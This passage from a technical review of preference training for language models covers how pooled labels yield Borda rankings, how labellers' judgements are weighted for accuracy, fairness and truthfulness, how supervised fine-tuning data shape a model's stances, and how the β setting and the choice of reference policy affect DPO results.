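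These gains are small, and standard measures of response diversity hardly changed. The bonuses helped more on mathematics problems chosen to be hard to explore. Li and colleagues kept only the roughly 12,000 problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to solve in two attempts, and checked answers with a program instead of a preference model. Given sixteen attempts at each problem in three mathematics benchmarks, models trained with plain DPO solved 56.9% of the problems on average, and those trained with the bonuses solved 61.9% to 62.8%. Exploration bonuses therefore seem most useful when good answers are rare under the reference model and easy to recognise once found. Human preferences often don't meet the second condition, because labellers can be as unfamiliar with an unusual answer as the reward model is.

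## Theory of how labellers' judgements are weighted and combined

The formulas above assign each response a single score for all labellers. When labellers want different things, no single set of scores can fit them all, but a reward model trained on their pooled labels still produces a single set. How it ranks responses then depends on how the Bradley-Terry loss combines the labellers' preferences, which the developer may never have considered.

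### The ranking that pooled labels produce

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers to a prompt A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone's labels follow their own ranking. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, and B wins every comparison with C. A would beat each rival in a head-to-head vote, but a reward model trained on the pooled labels gives B the highest score.

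The general result comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. With $K$ responses,

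$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

In the example, the counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. B comes first because it beats C so heavily.

The reason lies in the conditions for a minimum of the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

so each response's predicted win rate must equal its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must fall in the same order as the observed rates. Solving the three equations gives scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. A policy trained on these scores magnifies the error: at β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum makes the odds of B against A 21 times what they were under the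 reference. DPO has the same property, because it minimises the same loss in another form.

Weights can reverse the result. If the first group has a share $w$ of the total weight, A's Borda count is $w$ and B's is $1 - w/2$, so A leads only if $w$ exceeds two thirds.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels and that labellers see every pair of responses equally often, but in practice developers sample the pairs from a policy. In the example, A ranks first if labellers see A and B together more than twice as often as they see each of the other pairs. If the policy produces A and B equally often, this happens when C makes up less than a fifth of its responses. A later feedback round could therefore reverse the ranking of A and B because the policy had stopped producing C, even if no labeller had changed their mind.

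B is arguably a good choice here, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. A more serious objection to pooling is that a label records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users gain one point from the other content and 20% lose ten points. Users are then 1.2 points worse off on average, but 80% of the labels favour the change. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit, but developers would then have to rely on ratings, which are less consistent than comparisons.

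They also propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution can indicate disagreement. They tested it on a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm. The model detected the conflict without being told which labels were which. Marking down responses with uncertain scores made it much less likely to prefer answers in which a chatbot had been tricked into complying with a harmful request.

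Borda counts also give labellers a reason to lie. If a third of the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.6 and tie with A's. If slightly more did so, their favourite would win.

### The case for choosing a rule openly

Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision, has dealt with these problems for decades. Its best-known results show that desirable properties of such rules can conflict. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for instance, shows that under any deterministic voting rule where at least three options can win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

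*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes a similar case. It describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, and points out that preference training can amount to a Borda count even when its designers meant to stay neutral. If every available rule favours someone, a developer who keeps the default is still making a choice, without giving anyone a reason for it or a chance to object.

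A developer who openly chooses how to weight and combine labels must record who gave each one, and may have to sort people into groups that they would not choose for themselves. Social choice theory can show which properties of a combining rule conflict, but not which matter most or who has the authority to decide.

How much weight a labeller deserves also depends on the developer's goal, which might be more accurate labels, fair treatment of different groups, or protection against misreporting. The same labeller could deserve a high weight for one goal and a low weight for another.

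### Weighting for accuracy

Suppose every pair has a correct label and labeller $i$ gives it with probability $a_i$, independently of the others. If neither response is favoured in advance, the labels should be combined as

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ is better})}{P(y_2 \text{ is better})} = \sum_i s_i \log \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if labeller $i$ chose $y_1$ and −1 if they chose $y_2$. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, more than five times that of someone who is right 60% of the time. A labeller who guesses gets no weight. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their choice is evidence for the other response.

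Developers seldom know these accuracies. Dawid and Skene published the standard way to estimate them in 1979. In its simplest form, the method begins with provisional answers, such as the majority label on each pair. It estimates each labeller's accuracy as their average agreement with those answers, uses the accuracies to compute new probabilities for the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle:

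$$a_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} P(\text{labeller } i \text{ is correct on pair } j).$$

This method works well when labellers disagree because some are careless. When they disagree about values, it counts the minority's honest preferences as errors. In the three-answer example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The first group agrees with all three verdicts and the second group with only one, so the second group's estimated accuracy is one third and its weight is −0.69. Because that weight is negative, the method would count each preference the second group reports as evidence for the opposite preference.

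*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that a worker who wants a high reliability estimate can gain by copying the majority. For example, if the platform initially assumes that each of five workers is 70% accurate, and four of them choose the same answer, the method estimates a 99% chance that the fifth is right if they agree with the others and a 7% chance if they dissent.

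### Weighting for fairness between groups

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, state its objective as

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

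Suppose the first group in the example values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, the second values them at 0, 2 and 1, and the KL penalty is negligible. The best policy gives A one third of the time and B two thirds, and each group's average reward is 1.33. This policy doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same if the second group were 1% of the population. That may seem fair or absurd, depending on what divides the groups.

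The objective also compares reward levels across groups, but pairwise labels cannot identify those levels. Liu and colleagues note that researchers must therefore either fix the scale by convention or interpret only the comparisons between responses. The choice of zero point for each group's rewards affects which group counts as worst off. For example, adding one point to all of the second group's scores would fit its labels equally well, but the best policy would then give A two thirds of the time and B one third.

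Small groups pose a statistical problem too. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment on film reviews in which a majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. The cause is estimation error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a group with 5% of the labels has about 4.5 times the error it would have with all of them.

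Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a set of features from everyone's labels and only the weights on those features from each group's own labels. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. The method relies on the groups having something in common, and their analysis assumes that the developer knows which group each labeller belongs to.

Group robust preference optimisation, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to DPO. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) With $\mathcal{L}_g$ as the average DPO loss on group $g$'s labels, its basic form is

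$$\min_\pi \max_{w} \sum_g w_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\pi), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Ordinary pooling weights each group by its share of the labels, whereas this training procedure keeps moving weight towards the group with the highest loss. The zero point of the rewards no longer matters, since the loss depends only on differences between rewards. But a group can have a high loss because its members disagree. Its loss on a pair cannot fall below 0.69 if they split evenly, or below 0.33 if they split 90-10. The divided group could end up with most of the weight even though no policy would fit its labels better.

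### A mechanism against strategic reports

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) combines a fixed SFT reference, repeated feedback rounds and weights that change with each labeller's record. It addresses labellers who exaggerate their preferences to influence the result, like a reviewer who gives a 0 or a 10 to pull an average towards their real opinion. To discourage this, it bases a labeller's future weight on how well their reports predict what customers turn out to prefer.

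In each of $T$ rounds, which the paper imagines as weekly, the developer:

1. samples $m$ pairs of responses from the latest policy;
2. asks each of $N$ labellers for the probability that the first response in each pair is better;
3. averages the reports using the current weights, which are equal in the first round;
4. trains the policy by DPO on the averaged preferences;
5. deploys the policy and observes which response customers preferred;
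6. updates the weights.

The DPO loss printed in the paper has no term for the averaged probability, so it is unclear how a label of 0.6 would differ from one of 0.9 in training. The weight update is explicit:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{q}_{ij}^{\,t} - p_j^t\big)^2\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{T}}.$$

Here $\hat{q}_{ij}^{\,t}$ is labeller $i$'s report on pair $j$, and $p_j^t$ is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. Every weight shrinks over time, but an accurate labeller's shrinks more slowly, so their share of the total weight grows.

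With two labellers and 100 rounds, α is about 0.0785. Suppose customers always prefer the responses being judged. One labeller always reports 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04, and the other always reports 0.4, which gives 0.36. Each round multiplies the first labeller's weight by 0.997 and the second's by 0.972. After 100 rounds the weights are 0.73 and 0.057. The better labeller has 56% of the total weight after ten rounds, 78% after fifty and about 93% after 100.

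The case for truthfulness rests on a property of squared error. If a labeller believes that customers will prefer the first response with probability $q$ but reports $\hat{q}$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{q} - p)^2\big] = (\hat{q} - q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. A labeller who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. A labeller who wants to maximise their total weight over all rounds therefore has no reason to lie.

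Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the single best labeller in hindsight. They construct cases in which the regret of plain averaging grows in proportion to $T$, because one labeller is always right and the rest are badly wrong but never lose influence. They prove the same for taking the median report. For their mechanism, regret is at most

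$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}},$$

so the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

In the two-labeller example, averaging gives a report of 0.6 in every round and a regret of 12 over 100 rounds. The mechanism's regret is about 5, but the theorem guarantees only that it will not exceed 17.7. The guaranteed bound doesn't fall below averaging's regret until about round 217, more than four years in if rounds are weekly.

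The paper's simulation used Reddit summaries and DPO, but random numbers represented both the labellers' and the customers' preferences. In a run with five labellers and 100 rounds, the labellers' weights ended up in order of accuracy. With 100 labellers, the mechanism's average regret fell towards zero as the number of rounds increased, while the regret of averaging and of the median did not. These results confirm that the update rule behaves as the theorem predicts. Random labels contain no information about which summaries are good, and the paper does not report whether the trained model's summaries improved.

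### What the truthfulness proof assumes

Hao and Duan describe labellers who want to pull the combined judgement towards their own preference, but the utility function in their proof is the sum of a labeller's raw weights. Raw weight would matter directly to labellers if the developer paid them in proportion to it. Their influence, however, depends on their share of the total weight, and so also on how the other labellers perform.

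Replacing raw weight with share changes labellers' incentives only slightly. In an example with two equally weighted labellers, one pair per round and α = 0.0785, one labeller believes 0.7 and the other reports 0.9. The first would maximise their expected share after the round by reporting about 0.693.

The incentives change much more if labellers care about the outcome. Suppose a labeller believes 0.7 on every pair and wants the combined report to be close to that, while the other labeller always reports 0.3. An honest report gives a combined value of 0.50 in the first round. Reporting 1 gives 0.65 and lowers the labeller's expected next weight by only 0.7%. By the labeller's own beliefs, and with many pairs per round, 100 rounds of honesty would raise the combined value from 0.50 to 0.61. Reporting 1 every time would raise it from 0.65 to 0.75, which is closer to 0.7 at every stage. Exaggeration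 reduces the labeller's weight even less in longer projects, because α falls as $T$ rises. In the final round it has no penalty, because there are no later weights.

The same distinction explains why the 2024 paper calls the median untruthful, even though Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that taking the median gives people no reason to lie if they want the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. The 2024 paper assumes instead that labellers want their own report to be the one selected, in which case they would all converge on a common number. In 2026, Hao and Duan cited Moulin's result and showed that the median's regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even when everyone is honest.

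The mechanism also requires the developer to find out later which response in each pair customers preferred, but a deployed chatbot normally shows a customer only one response. A developer who can get that information could train on it directly, and the labellers would mainly be useful for providing judgements sooner.

The best single labeller is a sensible benchmark for measuring regret if one person might know the right answers. If labellers make independent mistakes, averaging their judgements can be more accurate than relying on any one of them, in which case averaging has negative regret. A mechanism that moves nearly all the weight to one labeller loses this advantage.

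When labellers' tastes differ, there may be no best labeller. Suppose customers are divided 60-40 as in the earlier example, one labeller from each group reports their own taste as 0 or 1, and the three kinds of pair are equally common. The first labeller's average error is 0.27 and the second's is 0.40. With α = 0.0785, the first labeller's share of the weight passes two thirds after 65 rounds, at which point A overtakes B in the pooled ranking, and reaches 75% after 100 rounds. The mechanism has gradually replaced an equal say for the two labellers with the majority's taste, without anyone learning anything about which answer is better. It would most reward a labeller who ignored their own taste and reported 0.6 whenever A was compared with another answer.

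### Earlier and later mechanisms

Much of the theory predates language-model fine-tuning. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers studied selfish forecasters, who want to maximise their own credibility. They found that truthful mechanisms with good guarantees are easy to design when the developer's loss is squared error, as it is for Hao and Duan. They also proved that no algorithm can make average regret vanish under absolute error when the forecasters are selfish. The guarantee therefore depends on how error is measured, and preference training is usually judged by other measures, such as win rates.

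Rupert Freeman and colleagues dealt with relative influence directly in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020). They update each forecaster's share $\pi_i$ by comparing that person's error $\ell_i$ with the weighted average error:

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \pi_i^t\Big(1 - \eta\big(\ell_i^t - \textstyle\sum_k \pi_k^t\, \ell_k^t\big)\Big).$$

The shares always add up to one, so there is no longer a gap between raw weight and share. The step size $\eta$ plays the role of α, and the two-labeller example would give almost the same result. With squared error, honesty maximises a forecaster's expected share in the next round, but the proof covers only forecasters who look one round ahead. For those who plan further, Freeman and colleagues found a truthful method whose regret diminished in experiments, but they did not prove that it always would. Forecasters who care about the prediction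 itself could still gain by exaggerating.

The 2026 paper applies Hao and Duan's update rule to problems with a checkable answer, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use. Sensors or transmission records reveal the truth after a delay. These problems fit the theory much better than customers' tastes do. If the later check is wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε, and the bound on average regret rises by 2ε. A more accurate new worker can also overtake an established one. With α = 0.0785 and an accuracy gap of 0.32, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight would need about 92 rounds to catch up.

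Another version of the mechanism asks only one worker per round, chosen with probability proportional to their weight. Hao and Duan prove that it is truthful under the same assumption about what workers want, and that its regret still grows only with the square root of $T$. However, it learns more slowly than the original. In simulations with five workers, the original mechanism raised the best worker's share above 0.9 within 500 rounds, while the one-worker version took 2,500 rounds to raise that worker's chance of being chosen to nearly 0.8.

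The paper also compares its rule with Hedge, a standard online-learning method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$. It proves that workers can gain by misreporting to Hedge, but not that the gain can be large. With a step size of 0.0785 and one pair per round, a worker whose belief is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.707, and the incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the step size falls. Yet in the paper's simulations, Hedge's average regret did not fall as the number of rounds increased. This suggests that the simulated workers exaggerated more than was in their interest.

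The simulated workers in the five-worker test were also unusually bad. One was off by at most 0.1, another was close to guessing, and the other three were usually wrong. The average of their reports would have been about 0.53 away from the truth, which put it on the wrong side of 0.5. Almost any method that could identify the good worker would have beaten averaging.

Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether radio channels were busy or idle, in 20 rounds of 20,000 training examples each. Their mechanism had the highest win rate of the methods they compared, at every model size they tried. They defined the win rate as the share of test prompts that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. It does not subtract prompts where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so a model could have a high win rate and still be less accurate than before. The workers' beliefs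 came from radio measurements, so the result has less bearing on human labellers than trials using people's ratings would.

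## Training experiments on the supervised stage and the reference policy

The SFT model can limit the final policy both as its starting point and as its reference. Researchers have tested both effects by changing the SFT data, the strength of the KL penalty and the reference policy.

### How SFT data set a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' answers to contested questions changed during SFT and preference training. They fine-tuned four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Developers normally use both to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

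The test set had 550 questions from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled five answers per question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 ratings by hand, and agreement was 92%.

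On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share by 0.38. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training, which is about when the first checkpoint was saved, so the change may have happened sooner. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, even though WildChat is more than five times as large, because 9% of the WildChat run is about 69,000 examples, while the whole Alpaca run used about 140,000.

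The models had learned the stance of their training data. On the topics tested, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of what they count as a change in values is therefore a tendency to refuse, learned from GPT-3.5.

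### Why ordinary preference data moved opinions less

The team then trained these SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that SFT generally sets a model's values and that later preference training "rarely realigns" them.

Bhatia and colleagues' own results on UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. On climate action, PPO raised the supportive share by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, mostly by replacing neutral answers. On immigration, SimPO raised it by 0.18, more than the 0.15 change from SFT on Alpaca in Llama-3-3B, which they treat as evidence that SFT strongly sets values. DPO changed no share by more than 0.13. None of the three methods turned a supportive model into an opposing one, so "rarely realigns" is fair if it means reversing a stance. Their stronger statement, that preference training causes minimal or no drift,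 doesn't fit these numbers.

The paper gives a good explanation for why the shifts weren't larger. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in style or length. If both answers support immigration and labellers prefer the clearer one, the label rewards clarity and carries almost no information about immigration.

To test this, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition the supporting answer was always labeled as preferred, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

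| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, preference training could clearly override the SFT model's stance. On abortion, the same model ended up almost entirely on one side or the other depending on the labels. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as amplifying stances that the SFT model already favours and only partly shifting it towards others. That fits immigration, but on six of the eleven topics the shift towards opposition was the larger one. (A stance that starts out common has less room to grow, which accounts for some of this.)

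The differences between DPO, PPO and SimPO are harder to interpret because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its margin, but the lower learning rates could also be responsible. SimPO moved the model towards support on several topics and hardly ever towards opposition. The model's starting point can explain this asymmetry, but the pull of a reference policy can't, because SimPO doesn't have one.

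PPO's effects were not always small either. In a model trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. When the labels favoured opposition, it also moved that model further than DPO did on eight of the eleven topics. The paper prints identical shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca, so it's unclear which model they belong to. PPO's effect may depend on the earlier training because PPO learns only from answers the policy samples. A model that learned to decline from WildChat seldom produces an opinion for the reward model to score, while an Alpaca model produces many.

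Some of the measurements are also ambiguous. On the topic labelled "racism", training the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B to prefer opposing answers raised "oppose" by 0.15 but also raised "support" by 0.18. GPT-4o may have counted support for anti-racist measures as support for the topic.

These experiments suggest that a developer who wants to change a model's stance needs either different SFT data or preference pairs that differ in stance. The stance may also change unintentionally, even with ordinary preference data.

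### How strongly to penalise departure from the SFT model

The DPO objective implies that a smaller β lets the trained model move further from its reference. Bhatia and colleagues write the opposite, but earlier experiments agree with the objective. In those experiments, reported in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs at several values of β. The models, both now several generations old, were the SFT model behind Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B, and Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column shows how often the Mistral model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in a held-out pair.

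| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% |

The best values of β were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 that Zephyr's and Tulu 2's developers had used. However, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu 2 worse than before preference training. Chance could account for some of the smaller gaps, since a win rate near 10% on the benchmark's 804 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point.

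At β = 0.005, the Mistral model ranked the most pairs correctly but wrote worse answers than at any other setting. Training can improve a model's ranking of existing answers while making the answers it writes worse. Part of the damage was concentrated in a few tokens. As β fell, the probabilities of more tokens moved far from their values under the reference policy. Among frequently occurring tokens, DPO reduced the probability of the end-of-response marker most, so answers grew longer. At β = 0.01, the average answer had 359 tokens, compared with 205 before DPO. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it allows an extreme change in one token if the rest of the response changes little.

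In the same experiments, the researchers also removed the reference from the DPO loss without adding SimPO's division by length, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference. At its best β, this loss gave a Mistral score of 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens. The reference had evidently been helping to control length, which SimPO does through its division by length.

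Tuning β also reversed a published comparison between DPO and ORPO, which merges supervised and preference training. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, while DPO scored only 13.42 with Zephyr's β of 0.1. With β = 0.01, DPO scored higher than ORPO. A claim that a new objective beats DPO therefore means little unless the researchers also tuned β for DPO.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

If the SFT model limits DPO, a better model might make a better reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as references. These models scored 20.55 and 34.40 on the same benchmark. The policy still started from its own SFT model, so only the reference changed. The table gives the best score across values of β.

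| Reference policy | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Using the stronger Mistral model as the reference improved the Mistral policy by four points but left Tulu 2 below its SFT score, and at β = 0.1 or less Tulu 2's output degenerated. With Llama 3, the best of the models, as the reference, the Mistral policy did slightly worse than with its own SFT model. The researchers suggest that a reference must resemble the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, which fits this explanation. The evidence from Tulu 2 and Llama 3 is weaker because the gain of 0.7 points is within the standard error and the two models tokenize text differently.

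In the successful case, the policy may have improved more by copying the reference than by learning from the preferences. The best β was 1, a hundred times the best value with the SFT reference. At such a high β, DPO stops updating on a pair soon after the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, so the policy mostly learns to rank answers as the reference does. The trained policy scored 20.25, just below the reference's 20.55, so a developer with access to that reference could have deployed it instead of training a new model.

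Yuan and colleagues make a better argument for using a stronger reference. When they used a SimPO-trained reference from the same Llama-3-8B family as the policy, their method scored higher than SimPO alone, so the policy probably surpassed its reference.

### Several references at once

Developers who don't know which reference is best could combine several. Give reference $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, with the weights adding up to one, and penalise the policy's weighted average divergence from all of them. The penalty on a response is then

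$$\sum_k \alpha_k \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}}.$$

Gholamali Aminian and colleagues showed in 2025 that a weighted average of KL penalties to several references is equivalent to the ordinary penalty with a single reference proportional to their weighted geometric mean. In the DPO loss, the reference margin becomes the weighted average of the individual margins. An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), uses an approximation that leads to a harmonic mean instead. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-40}$, the geometric mean is $10^{-30}$, but the harmonic mean is $2 \times 10^{-40}$ and depends almost entirely on the lower probability.

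In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven reference models from five model families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared three methods: MRPO, a simpler weighted sum of separate DPO losses, and ordinary DPO with each reference alone. All versions corrected for response length. They measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

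On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, DPO with a single reference beat every combination of references for six of the seven references tested. On UltraFeedback, one combination had a higher average than the single references, but the error bars were large. That combination was a sum of DPO losses, each weighted in proportion to its reference's accuracy on separate validation pairs.

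The original MRPO weights did poorly because the formula gives a reference more influence on a pair when it assigns the two answers very different probabilities, whether or not it favours the right one. The formula also computes the weights from the same pair that the policy is about to train on. When Wu and Echarghaoui applied the confidence rule to validation pairs instead, most of the weight went to Phi-3, which was the most confident reference and often wrong. On UltraFeedback, which has longer responses, the original method produced numerical errors within the first five batches.

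They conclude that a reference mainly keeps text coherent while the preference pairs supply most of the training signal, so one reference is enough. Their experiment doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. They trained for one pass over 5,000 pairs and didn't fully tune β, and most of the references were about equally accurate. Their test also measured ranking rather than writing, and the Mistral model at β = 0.005 shows how much the two can differ. The test could therefore have missed the kind of degenerate output that Tulu 2 produced with a mismatched reference. The result is more convincing as evidence that running seven references isn't worth the extra computation, since even the favourable test showed no clear benefit.

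### Moving the reference

Another option is to keep one reference but update it during a single training run. Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed TR-DPO in 2024, which either moves the reference gradually towards the current policy or replaces it with the current policy after a fixed number of steps. Liu, Liu and Cohan cite TR-DPO as evidence that updating the reference improves DPO, and TR-DPO beat DPO by 7.5 points in the 2026 tests by Yuan and colleagues.

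In theory, re-anchoring on unchanged labels resembles training with a smaller β, and the 2024 experiments show that changing β alone can shift results by several points. A fair test would therefore compare moving and fixed references across many values of β. Yuan and colleagues tried only two values for DPO, so some of TR-DPO's gain could come from a better effective penalty rather than from moving the reference.

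Pre-DPO, from 2025, changes the reference between two complete runs. The developer first trains a policy on the preference pairs, then retrains from the original SFT model with that policy as the reference. Both runs start from the same model, but in the second the pairs no longer start with equal weight. At β = 0.1, a pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5 if the first run widened its margin by 20, and with 0.12 if the first run narrowed it by 20. The second run therefore concentrates on preferences that the policy learned in the first. This could filter out mistaken labels, but it could equally suppress correct labels that were hard to learn in the first run, including those from a minority whose preferences conflict with the majority's.

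### Whether a better SFT score gives a better final model

Developers often use test scores to choose an SFT model for further training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on mathematics by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters. They applied SFT on worked solutions, then group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A program checked the answers, so the experiments used no preference labels or learned reward model.

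SFT scores only partly predicted scores after reinforcement learning. For Llama-3-8B, they explained 43% of the variation in final scores. For Llama and Mistral-NeMo-12B, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.69 and 0.78, so a model that did better after SFT usually did better at the end. In the exceptions, training raised SFT scores but reduced the gains from reinforcement learning. Training Mistral for eight passes over the same examples gave higher SFT scores than two passes, but a worse final model. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but left less room for later improvement. With Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly improved scores before reinforcement learning, but in some runs the final model was worse than one that had skipped SFT.

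Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model starts to memorise. The other is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves every problem in 8 of 256 attempts scores only 3% on a single attempt, but about 90% on Pass@64. A model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest scores 25% on both. The second model looks better after SFT, but the first has more to gain from reinforcement learning, which can make occasional correct answers common but can't learn from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong.

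The rank correlation with final performance rose to between 0.92 and 0.98 for Pass@64. The correlation for held-out loss reached 0.90 and 0.94 for the two models, but this loss can't be used to compare SFT datasets that have different validation examples. Kang and colleagues reported the best result from several runs and checkpoints for each model, so these figures apply to developers who can repeat the reinforcement learning and keep the best result.

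Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, changed the SFT loss instead of the data. They trained models on logic puzzles with several losses, then gave them all identical reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that gave the best score after SFT used only tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability. The model trained with that loss scored worst after reinforcement learning. Pass@k after SFT didn't always predict the final ranking either. It may be more useful for choosing data or the number of training passes under one loss than for comparing different losses.

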